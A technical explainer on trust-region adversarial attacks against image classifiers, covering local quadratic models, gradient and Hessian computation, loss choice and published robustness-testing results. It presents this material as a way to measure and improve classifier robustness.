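# Trust-region attacks on image classifiers: the local quadratic model and the step-acceptance ratio

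## Adversarial images and the trust-region idea

A trust-region attack is a method for making an image classifier err by altering a correctly labeled image in small steps. Before each step, it builds a simple formula to predict how the classifier's scores will respond to small changes to the image. It uses this formula only within a small region around the current image, called the trust region. After the step, the gap between the predicted and actual response determines how large the next region may be. Researchers use such attacks mainly to measure a classifier's robustness, and sometimes to produce training images that improve it.

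The trust-region idea comes from numerical optimisation. Goldfeld, Quandt and Trotter described an early form in 1966 as "quadratic hill-climbing", and Fletcher used the term "restricted-step methods" in his 1980 textbook. Sorensen seems to have first used the term "trust region" in 1982, and Steihaug adapted the method to large problems a year later. In December 2018, Yao, Gholami and colleagues applied it to adversarial images in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*. They aimed to match the strongest attack of the time without its long running time and laborious tuning. They published the work at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in 2019.

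### Images, scores and perturbations

A classifier takes an image as a vector, or list, of brightness values between 0 and 1. A colour image has three values for each point, so a 32-by-32 image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 3,072 values. A 299-by-299 image from ImageNet, a test set with 1,000 classes, has 268,203. "Pixel" below means one of these values.

The network turns the list into one score per class, the logits z₁, z₂ and so on. A final operation, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

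pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier chooses the class with the largest logit as the label. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, so it chooses the first. To change the label, an attacker only needs to make one rival's logit exceed the true class's. The margin f, the true class's logit minus the rival's, measures how close the attack is to succeeding. If the first class is the true one, f is 2 for the second class, and the attack succeeds against that rival when f falls below zero. This assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute derivatives through it.

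An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to the image that changes the prediction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet picture by moving its pixel values no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Two measures of size recur in this literature:

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).
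- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow visibly different changes. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets every pixel change, but none by more than the limit, so the result tends to look like faint noise over the whole picture. A limit on the ℓ2 norm restricts the total size of the change but not how it is spread across the image. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 length of 1 is enough to move one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, which a viewer might notice, or to shift all 3,072 colour values by about 0.018 each, which a viewer probably would not. Neither norm matches human sight exactly, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) say in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance measure does. They use these two norms, along with a count of altered pixels, because earlier work had settled on them.

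### Two tasks, and why testers want fast, strong attacks

An attack may have one of two tasks. In both, x₀ denotes the original image and every pixel must stay between 0 and 1.

- **Greatest harm within a budget:** minimise f(x₀ + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget.
- **Smallest perturbation:** minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the label of x₀ + δ differing from that of x₀.

The budget task yields a success rate at one chosen ε, and the smallest-perturbation task yields a typical distance, usually a mean or median. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, that these two figures cannot be compared directly. Finding the smallest perturbation is also the harder problem. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*.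 An attack can enforce a budget by projecting any image that leaves the permitted ball back into it, but no such simple projection guarantees that the label changes. A tester can still use a budget attack for the smallest-perturbation task by running it repeatedly, doubling or halving ε until one value fails and another succeeds, and then searching between them, as Cinà and colleagues do in their benchmark.

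A successful attack proves that a perturbation of a certain size can fool the classifier, but a failed attack may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack was weak. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks. Four years later, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a standard set of attacks. In all but two cases they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

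Speed matters because testers attack thousands of images, often on many networks. It matters even more in adversarial training, which runs the attack repeatedly to generate adversarial images for the network to learn from. Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to run CW, a strong attack, on 1,000 ImageNet images, which is too slow for adversarial training. Yao and colleagues judge an attack by its running time, the size of its perturbations, and whether the resulting images fool other networks.

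### The attacks used for comparison

Six earlier or rival attacks serve as reference points below. Three of them address the budget task, usually by raising the classifier's training loss, which is equivalent to minimising f with the sign reversed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel once, by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, each of a fixed size, and projects the image back into the budget ball around the original after each step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. Croce and Hein's revision, Auto-PGD (APGD), adds momentum and halves the step size when progress stalls.

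The other three look for the smallest perturbation. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty that applies until the label changes. The right weight differs from image to image, so Carlini and Wagner's experiments searched over 20 values with 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps in all. The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) of Rony and colleagues avoids the weight. It takes a gradient step and rescales the perturbation to a set length. It makes that length slightly shorter if the image already fools the classifier and slightly longer if it does not.

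### Gradient, Hessian and local model

All six attacks depend on the gradient g, which lists how fast the function changes as each pixel brightens. One backward pass through the network computes it. The gradient gives the slope at a single point, and the slope may differ a short distance away. The Hessian H describes how the slope varies. Its entry for pixels i and j is the rate at which the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j brightens. H has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 72 billion for the larger ImageNet image, so a practical attack computes the product of H with a given vector without ever writing out H.

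Together they give the second-order Taylor approximation, which estimates f after a step d from the current image x:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g·d + ½ d·Hd

The sum of the last two terms is the local model m(d), the predicted change in f. A second-order attack uses both terms, while a first-order attack drops the term in H and uses only the slope.

Lu (2025) stresses in *Practical Topics in Optimization* that both predictions are good only when d is small enough. Suppose that the slope along some direction is −4 and the curvature is 6. For a step of length 0.1, the first-order model predicts a change of −0.40 and the second-order model predicts −0.37, but for a step of length 1 they predict −4 and −1. The second-order prediction uses more information, but it still assumes that the curvature stays at 6 along the whole step, and we can't tell from the formula how far that assumption holds.

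### From a fixed step to a trust region

In PGD, the user picks one step size for the whole run. Lu's analysis of the simplest case, gradient descent on a quadratic bowl, shows why there may be no good choice. If each step is η times the gradient, it multiplies the remaining error along a direction with curvature λ by |1 − ηλ|, so the error grows if ηλ exceeds 2. If the bowl has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the steep direction requires η below 0.02. Even with the best permitted value, the error shrinks by only about 2% per step, and halving it takes about 35 steps. PGD's sign steps are also the same length whether the slope is steep or shallow, so near a minimum inside the budget ball, a pixel can keep jumping back and forth across its best value.

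A neural network's loss surface is less regular than a bowl-shaped function, but experiments on networks also suggest that varying the step size works better than fixing it. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes, and every run tended to level off at a lower loss than APGD reached. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues found that the top-ranked attacks all varied their step size.

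A trust region replaces the fixed step with a limit on step length that the attack adjusts as it runs. The attack tries the best step according to m(d) among those no longer than a radius Δ, then compares the model's prediction with the result. Δ can grow if the prediction was accurate and shrinks if it was poor. APGD also adapts its step size, but it can only reduce it, and only at preset checkpoints, the first of which comes after 22% of the iterations. DeepFool computes a step length from a local model but never compares that model's prediction with the outcome.

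**The trust region, of radius Δ, is centred on the current image and moves with it, while the perturbation budget, of radius ε, is fixed around the original image.** Ten steps of length 0.5 can each stay within a trust region of radius 0.5 and still move the image a distance of 5 from the original, which only a budget would prevent. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Yao and colleagues write the trust-region radius as ε, the usual letter for the budget. DDN's sphere can also be mistaken for a trust region because it grows and shrinks in much the same way, but it is centred on the original image.

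Line search is the other classical way to avoid a fixed step. It picks a direction first, often straight against the gradient, and then looks for a suitable distance along it. A trust-region method sets the maximum distance first and then finds the direction and length of the step together. This difference nearly disappears for a first-order model in the ℓ2 norm, because the best step always points against the gradient and Δ only sets its length. When the model includes curvature, shrinking Δ can change the direction of the best step as well as shorten it.

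### The loop in six steps

Starting from the original image and an initial radius, the attack repeats the following:

1. **Model.** Compute g at the current image x, and for a second-order attack the means of multiplying by H. This gives m(d).
2. **Solve.** Find the step d that minimises m(d) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ Δ. This is the subproblem.
3. **Clip.** Set every pixel of x + d that leaves the valid range to the nearest valid value. If there is a budget, bring the image back within ε of the original as well.
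4. **Compare.** Run the classifier on the new image and compute the acceptance ratio ρ, the actual change in f divided by the change the model predicted for the step taken.
5. **Accept or reject.** Keep the new image if ρ is high enough; otherwise stay at x.
6. **Resize.** Enlarge Δ after a good prediction, reduce it after a poor one, and leave it alone in between.

If the model predicts that f will fall by 2.0 and f falls by 1.8, ρ is 0.9 and the prediction was close. If f rises instead, ρ is negative, and the attack should discard the step and try again from the same image with a smaller Δ.

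The six steps follow the standard method in optimisation. Yao and colleagues' published attack differs from it at step 5 by keeping every new image, whatever the value of ρ, and using the ratio only to resize the region. It also has no overall budget and stops at the first image that the classifier mislabels. Cinà and colleagues therefore class it as a smallest-perturbation attack, although its loop never shortens a successful perturbation.

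## Building the local model: gradient and curvature

Before computing derivatives, the attacker chooses the function f that the local model will approximate. The usual choices are the logit margin and cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise during training. Lowering the margin and raising the cross-entropy both push an image toward a wrong label, but the derivatives of the two functions behave very differently.

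### Margin or cross-entropy

For an image whose true class is t, cross-entropy is

CE = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss (CE) is close to 0 when the classifier gives the true class a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The attack increases CE by minimising f = −CE.

Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the logits, one row per class, and let y be a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Then

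∇CE = Jᵀ(p − y) = Σⱼ pⱼ ∇(zⱼ − zₜ)

where the sum runs over the rivals. The second form follows from the first because the probabilities add up to 1. Each rival contributes the gradient of its logit minus the true class's, weighted by its probability, and the weights add up to 1 − pₜ. If pₜ is 0.9999, they add up to 0.0001, and the gradient nearly vanishes however steep the logits are. The margin's gradient, ∇(zₜ − zⱼ), has no such weight.

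A step of fixed length needs only the gradient's direction, so a small gradient is a problem only because of rounding. For example, multiplying the network's last layer by 10 turns the logits 5, 3 and 0 into 50, 30 and 0. No label changes, but the second class's probability falls from 0.12 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the factor is 100, single-precision arithmetic rounds that probability to zero, and the whole gradient becomes zero too.

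Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the same attack far more effective. Across 43 defended networks, their most reliable fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin. The choice of loss made little difference on networks defended against ℓ2 perturbations.

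Cross-entropy is also harder to predict than the margin. Suppose there are two classes and a step reduces the margin from 10 to 0 at a constant rate. A first-order model of the margin would be exact. Cross-entropy, however, rises from about 0.00005 to 0.69, while its first-order model predicts a rise of 0.0005 and its second-order model a rise of 0.003. Even with curvature, the acceptance ratio ρ is about 250, so a rule that enlarges the region whenever ρ is high would enlarge it despite the poor prediction.

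The margin has a weakness too, because its size depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a third loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. On individual networks, the margin did up to 21% worse than this loss and never more than 5% better. A trust-region attack needs this correction less, because doubling every logit also doubles g, H, the predicted change and the actual change, which leaves the best step and ρ the same. Dividing by another logit gap would also add curvature to a function that might otherwise have none.

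### Choosing the rival class

Yao and colleagues build their model on the margin, which means that they have to pick a rival. Their rule is to take the class j with the smallest value of

(zₜ − zⱼ) / ‖∇(zₜ − zⱼ)‖

This is the distance at which the margin would reach zero if its slope stayed constant. A rival with a margin of 2 and a slope of 4 is 0.5 away, while a rival with a margin of 3 and a slope of 10 is 0.3 away, so the attack targets the second one even though its logit is lower. The formula doesn't specify which norm of the gradient to use. It should be the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack, because an ℓ∞ attack can move every pixel by the full amount at once.

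Taking the largest value instead gives the hardest class. Yao and colleagues include this test because it may be easier to make a network classify a pedestrian as a cyclist than as a car. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the average relative perturbation in the ℓ2 norm was 0.66% for the nearest class and 0.99% for the hardest.

Either rule needs the gradient of every candidate's logit, which takes about ten backward passes on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. For the hardest-class test on ImageNet, Yao and colleagues considered only the 100 highest-ranked classes. Their algorithm chooses the rival class once, before the loop begins, although the loop stops as soon as any class overtakes the true one. If the image moves toward a different class's boundary, the local model is still built for the original rival. A tester can repeat the choice at each step, but this requires more backward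 passes. Cross-entropy avoids the choice because its gradient already combines all the rival classes.

### What the gradient and the Hessian contribute

Written out pixel by pixel, the local model is

m(d) = Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

The first sum treats each pixel separately. The second adds the curvature of f along each pixel and the interactions between pixels. For example, if Hᵢⱼ is −2 for two different pixels, brightening both by 0.5 lowers f by 0.5 more than brightening each one separately would in total.

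The Hessian can also be used to estimate the gradient at the end of the step, which is g + Hd. Along a descent direction, positive curvature flattens the slope as the image moves, so each further increase in step length lowers the objective by less. Negative curvature steepens the slope. Halving a step halves the linear term gᵀd but quarters the quadratic term ½dᵀHd, so in a small enough trust region the step depends almost entirely on g, and H matters only when the radius Δ is large.

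### Why the margin of a ReLU network has no curvature

ResNet and VGG, two common families of image classifier, use the ReLU activation, max(0, u), which leaves a positive input u unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Around almost any image, a small enough change to the pixels does not change the sign of any neuron's input. Each layer then only multiplies and adds, so the logits are a linear function of the pixels, z = Jx + b. Convolution, pooling and batch normalisation (whose settings are fixed at test time) preserve this linearity. The margin is therefore also linear, and H is zero. The only exceptions are images for which some neuron's input is exactly zero. These fill no volume in the space of images, which is why H is usually said to be zero "almost everywhere".

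A zero Hessian does not make the margin straight across the whole trust region. Take a single pixel x and the margin

f(x) = 2 − 4x + 12 max(0, x − 0.5)

At x = 0 the slope is −4 and the curvature is 0. For a step of 0.4, the model correctly predicts a fall of 1.6. For a step of 0.8 it predicts a fall of 3.2, but the slope turns positive at 0.5 and f ends up 0.4 higher than at x = 0, so ρ is −0.125. The derivatives at x = 0 don't reveal the kink, so the attack can detect it only by trying the step and checking the result. A trust region is therefore useful even when the model has no second-order term.

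Yao and colleagues omit H for ReLU networks for this reason. If a tester keeps it, the software returns a matrix of zeros, and the "second-order" attack takes the same steps as a first-order one but requires more computation.

### The curvature of cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has curvature even in a ReLU network, because the softmax and the logarithm bend the linear logits. Differentiating Jᵀ(p − y) once more gives two terms:

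H of CE = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)∇²zⱼ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal, and ppᵀ has entry pᵢpⱼ for classes i and j. The second term contains the logits' Hessians, which are zero in a ReLU network, so only the first term remains.

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, proved that this matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that cross-entropy never curves downward in any direction. A short way to see it is to let v = Jd be the list of changes that a step d makes to the logits. The curvature term is then

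d·Hd = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ)²

This is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, so it cannot be negative. It is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, because a common shift does not change the softmax output. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ therefore maps the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to zero, so the rank of H, its number of independent curved directions, is at most the number of classes minus one. Yao and colleagues state the slightly looser limit of the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, so at most 9 of its 3,072 input directions are curved.

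Because f is −CE, its Hessian is the negative of this matrix, so f curves downward or not at all. Unless the gradient is zero, the model therefore has no minimum inside the trust region, and the best step goes to the edge.

With two classes, the only curved direction is the gradient's, so curvature changes the predicted size of the effect but cannot change the direction of the best ℓ2 step. With more classes it can, although often by very little. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that H approaches rank one, with its curved direction parallel to the gradient, when there are many classes, the classifier is confident, and the other classes share the remaining probability equally.

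Singla and colleagues checked this on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. For each image, they found the change that most increased the predicted loss, once with H and once without it, under a penalty on the size of the change. The two changes were almost the same when the classifier was confident but clearly different when it was unsure. They wanted to explain which pixels matter to a prediction, but their calculation is the trust-region subproblem with a penalty in place of the radius. An attack usually starts from a confident prediction and ends near a boundary between classes, so the curvature of cross-entropy is most likely to help in its last steps.

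### Smooth activations

Swish, the activation u · sigmoid(αu), resembles ReLU but bends gradually. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) show in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* that its second derivative has a maximum of α/2, at u = 0. This maximum is 0.5 for the usual α of 1. The second derivative approaches zero for large inputs of either sign.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, worked out what such an activation does to the Hessian of a logit. Every hidden neuron k adds one term:

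∇²z = Σₖ aₖ σ″(uₖ) bₖbₖᵀ

In this sum, bₖ is the gradient of the neuron's input with respect to the pixels, σ″(uₖ) is the activation's second derivative at that input, and aₖ is the rate at which the logit changes with the neuron's output. The Hessian of the margin is the true class's sum minus the rival's. In a ReLU network, σ″ is zero at every neuron, so the sum is zero. With Swish the sum is generally nonzero, and since aₖ can have either sign, the margin may curve upward in some directions and downward in others. The number of classes no longer limits the Hessian's rank. Cross-entropy gains the same kind of curvature through its second term, so it may now curve downward too.

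Singla and Feizi used their formula to bound the curvature over all possible images. In networks of two, three and four layers trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, these bounds let them find the provably closest adversarial image in about 44%, 23% and 20% of cases, respectively. Without a training penalty on curvature, however, the bounds can become so large that they guarantee little, especially in deep networks.

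Testers may soon encounter smooth networks whose activation functions curve much more sharply than standard Swish. Yu and colleagues varied the peak of the activation's second derivative, σ″, in networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training each setting only once. Accuracy under attack was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, which is 8 to 20 times that of standard Swish. Their explanation concerns the Hessian with respect to the network's weights, but σ″ is also a factor in the Hessian with respect to the pixels.

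### Computing curvature without the full matrix

A 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. The Hessian for one such image at one step has about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries and would fill about 90 GB in single precision. The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image takes up only about 38 MB, but it is still slow to compute. *Deferred Poisoning*, a 2024 paper on training data that secretly weakens a network, reports that the computation takes about 8 seconds for CIFAR-10 images on an NVIDIA 3090 Ti graphics card.

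Automatic differentiation, the software technique behind backward passes, avoids the full matrix. It gives the product Hv, which is all the attack needs, in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current image and keep the record of how the software computed it.
2. Form the single number g·v, holding v fixed.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the pixels. The result is Hv.

Each Hessian-vector product takes a small constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate f once, according to *Adaptive Regularization within Trust Region Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), whereas the full Hessian requires one product for every pixel. Using products instead of the full matrix also reduces memory use from quadratic to linear in the number of pixels. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a study of poisoned training data, uses such products to find the most strongly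 curved directions around CIFAR images. The methods that solve the trust-region subproblem also need only these products, not the full matrix.

For cross-entropy in a ReLU network, the attack can compute J once, with one backward pass per class, and then multiply any vector by Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J without running the network again. On CIFAR-10, ten backward passes are enough for any number of products at a given image. Singla and colleagues used the same formula to find all the curved directions for an ImageNet image and a ResNet-50 in about 4.2 seconds on an older card, a GTX 1080 Ti.

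The other way round the full matrix is to compare two gradients a short distance apart:

Hv ≈ [∇f(x + ηv) − ∇f(x)] / η

This finite difference requires one extra gradient, but the user has to choose η. If η is too large, the curvature changes over the step, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference. In MNIST tests, the attack in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) worked best with η below 10⁻⁵. Above 10⁻⁴ it became clearly weaker, and at 10⁻² most of its images no longer fooled the network. These values do not carry over directly to other attacks, because the distance between the points where the two gradients are computed is η times the length of v.

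On the margin of a ReLU network, a finite-difference estimate of curvature is zero if no neuron switches between the two points. If one does, the estimate is the jump in slope divided by η. With η at 10⁻⁵, a jump of 0.1 gives a curvature of 10,000, which describes only the kink and not the function on either side of it. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, a method for fast adversarial training, describe full Hessians as computationally impractical for large problems and estimate curvature along a single direction from two gradients.

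### Tests of second-order attacks

In theory, curvature should help little against ReLU networks and somewhat more against smooth ones. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this, although few experiments compare attacks using the same amount of computation.

Yao and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in their study of large-batch training. In two one-step attacks, they replaced g, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, with H⁻¹g, the direction Newton's method uses. The budgets were 0.1 (ℓ∞) and 2.8 (ℓ2) on MNIST, and 0.02 (ℓ∞) and 1.2 (ℓ2) on CIFAR-10. The table gives an ordinarily trained network's accuracy under each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

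| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| ℓ∞ step from g | 60.37% | 15.25% |
| ℓ∞ step from H⁻¹g | 82.04% | 29.64% |
| ℓ2 step from g | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| ℓ2 step from H⁻¹g | 33.21% | 22.93% |

Yao and colleagues say the second-order attacks work well on MNIST but are weaker than gradient attacks in most of their CIFAR-10 experiments. But their figures for these networks show the second-order attacks are weaker on both datasets.

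They offer two explanations. First, H has rank at most ten on CIFAR-10, in a space of about 3,000 dimensions, so solving equations with it is numerically unstable. Second, the curvature of the loss has little to do with how easily an image crosses a boundary. They compared two networks that differed only in the batch size used for training. One had less than half the other's largest curvature on test images (100 against 235) and less than half its gradient, but its accuracy under attack was only 13%, compared with 31% for the other. They conclude that an attack should aim at the decision boundary, as the margin does, instead of merely raising the loss.

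A third possible reason is that dividing by H shortens the step in strongly curved directions. That helps when minimizing a convex function, but this attack tries to increase the loss, which rises fastest in those directions. Suppose the loss has slope 1 along each of two directions and curvatures of 10 and 1. A step of length 1 raises the quadratic model by 1.6 along H⁻¹g and by 4.2 along the plain gradient, while the true trust-region step raises it by 6.1. The 2018 result is therefore stronger evidence against using the Newton direction than against using curvature at all.

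Yao and colleagues' trust-region paper, later the same year, gave curvature a fairer trial. It used the margin, solved the trust-region subproblem, and attacked two CIFAR-10 networks with Swish activations, an AlexNet and a fully connected network, or MLP. Their accuracies before the attack were 76.6% and 62.4%. The radius stayed at 1 for all ten iterations, so the test isolates the effect of H from that of resizing the region. These are the accuracies that remained:

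| Iterations | AlexNet, g only | AlexNet, g and H | MLP, g only | MLP, g and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.51% | 50.96% | 47.63% | 47.84% |
| 2 | 28.17% | 26.97% | 33.70% | 33.37% |
| 3 | 12.45% | 10.73% | 22.24% | 21.49% |
| 5 | 2.61% | 1.79% | 8.13% | 7.39% |
| 10 | 0.46% | 0.44% | 0.27% | 0.20% |

Yao and colleagues write that the second-order attack was ahead at every iteration, but it was slightly behind on the MLP's first step. Everywhere else it was ahead by at most 1.72 percentage points. At every point in the full results, giving the first-order attack one extra step lowered accuracy more than switching to the second-order attack. A first-order step needs one gradient, while a second-order step needs a gradient and at least one Hessian product, usually several. Yao and colleagues give no running times for this test, though they say the second-order version takes significantly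 more computation. On these figures, a tester with limited time would do better to run more first-order steps.

Qian and colleagues returned to the direction H⁻¹g in 2022, but they repeated the step several times and built it from g, Hg, H²g and so on, using finite differences to compute the products. Their ℓ∞ budget was 8/255. On a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD left 42.86% accuracy, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack ensemble left 40.59%, and the second-order attack left 38.19%. The second-order attack's lead was larger on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the three attacks left 55.37%, 48.66% and 40.31% accuracy, respectively.

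AutoAttack was stronger than the second-order attack on some networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with SOAR, a curvature-based defence, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 19.66%, compared with 35.45% for the second-order attack. AutoAttack was also stronger on the CIFAR-10 networks that Qian and colleagues had trained on their own adversarial images. A tester who ran only the second-order attack on these networks would have overestimated their robustness.

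Qian and colleagues report that their attack needs fewer than 4 iterations where PGD needs 7 or 20, but this comparison ignores the computation within each iteration. At the accuracy settings they recommend, one CIFAR-10 iteration uses 65 to 117 vectors in the series g, Hg, H²g, and each new vector requires a gradient. Three iterations therefore take about 200 gradients or more, roughly ten times as many as 20-step PGD. The vector counts are also strangely high. If the loss was cross-entropy and the ResNet had its usual ReLU activations, H has rank at most 9 and the series can contain at most ten independent vectors. Needing 65 suggests that rounding errors or neurons switching on or off affected the finite differences.

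### Recovering curvature from kinks

A ReLU network's Hessian is zero at almost every point, but its gradient still changes over any distance that a trust region is likely to cover. Averaging the Hessian over nearby images does not capture this change, because the average is also zero. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the function over nearby images and then takes the Hessian of the result.

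Their method rests on Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian noise. If δ is noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel and q is a function of the image, then

E[δ q(x + δ)] / σ² = E[∇q(x + δ)]

where E denotes the average over the noise. The left side contains no derivatives. If q tends to be higher whenever a certain pixel happens to be brighter, the product of that pixel's noise and q is positive on average, and its size gives the average slope. Applying the same idea to the gradient gives the slope of the gradient, which is a Hessian:

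Smoothed H = E[δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ] / σ²

Earlier proofs of this kind of formula required a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks lack. Torop and colleagues proved that the formula gives the Hessian of the averaged function whenever f has a bounded slope, as ReLU networks do. For a single ReLU at its kink, the formula gives a curvature of about 0.4/σ, or 4 when σ is 0.1, so the curvature increases as the average gets narrower.

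To estimate the matrix, they draw a set of random perturbations, compute the gradient at each, multiply each perturbation by its gradient as in the formula, and average the results. They then average the matrix with its transpose, because a true Hessian is symmetric. In an image with n pixel values, the noise typically has length σ√n, so setting σ to r/√n makes the estimate describe a ball of radius r. This suits a trust region, since the attack could set r to the trust-region radius Δ.

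The most direct evidence on whether curvature improves the local model comes from Torop and colleagues, who predicted a logit of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at random points around each image and measured the mean squared error. Within a radius of 1, the error was 5.0 with the ordinary gradient, 0.49 with the averaged gradient, and 0.12 with the averaged gradient and smoothed Hessian. Within a radius of 0.25, the errors were 0.30, 0.013 and 0.001, in the same order.

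The gains were much smaller when Torop and colleagues used the same local models to attack. Each attack took a single step, chosen to minimise the predicted probability of the network's current label within an ℓ2 ball, which is the trust-region subproblem. At a radius of 0.4, accuracy fell to 34.0% with the ordinary gradient, 17.0% with the averaged gradient, and 15.0% with the smoothed Hessian added, so nearly all of the improvement came from averaging the gradient. At a radius of 1, adding curvature weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 4.5% compared with 0% for the averaged gradient alone. The researchers suggest that the network is too irregular over that distance for a quadratic to approximate. The two tests also use different points. The first checks the model at random points, but an attack moves to the point where the model predicts the greatest success, and a model's errors are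 often largest there.

The full matrix has too many entries for ImageNet, so Torop and colleagues propose estimating only its most curved directions. An attack can also avoid storing the matrix by computing its product with a vector from the sampled perturbations and gradients, one pair at a time. But every estimate uses many gradients, and the tests gave each method only one step. An attacker could spend the same number of gradients on a longer first-order attack, and the published figures do not include that comparison.

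### Curvature research in 2025 and 2026

Some of the latest work uses curvature in attacks where the attacker sees only the network's chosen label and cannot compute gradients. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) estimates the curvature of the boundary between classes to guide its attack, and finds a connection between this curvature and robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the largest eigenvalue of the loss's pixel Hessian, which is the loss's strongest curvature in any direction, as a proxy for the boundary's curvature. On 1,000 ImageNet images, its attack passed through more strongly curved regions than the attacks it was compared with and reduced its perturbations faster, especially early on.

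These findings need not conflict with the 2018 result that curvature did not track robustness, because the studies measured different things. In a ReLU network, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities as well as the logits, so it shrinks toward zero wherever the classifier is confident. Rescaling the logits, for example by multiplying the last layer by 100, can remove this curvature without moving the decision boundary. A tester who reports "low curvature" as a sign of robustness should therefore say whether it refers to the loss or the boundary.

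## Solving for the step inside the trust region

After building the local model m(d), the attack searches for the step d, no longer than Δ, that minimizes m. If the model is linear, a one-line formula gives this step in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. A quadratic model is harder to minimize. Several good methods work in an ℓ2 ball, but no efficient method can solve every case in an ℓ∞ box unless P = NP.

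### The linear model

Without the curvature term, the subproblem is to minimise g·d subject to ‖d‖ ≤ Δ. In the ℓ2 norm, g·d equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is lowest when d points straight against g and is as long as the region allows:

d = −Δ g/‖g‖₂, with m(d) = −Δ‖g‖₂

In the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel has its own separate limit. The term gᵢdᵢ is lowest when dᵢ has the full size Δ and the opposite sign to gᵢ:

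d = −Δ sign(g), with m(d) = −Δ‖g‖₁

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A pixel with zero gradient can take any permitted value, and software normally leaves it unchanged because sign(0) is 0.

The ℓ∞ formula is the sign-gradient step of FGSM and PGD, except that its length adapts with Δ. Yao and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed radius, which on a ReLU network in the ℓ∞ norm is a fixed-length sign attack on the margin. Comparing this version with repeated FGSM therefore tests the choice of f and of step length, not the trust region.

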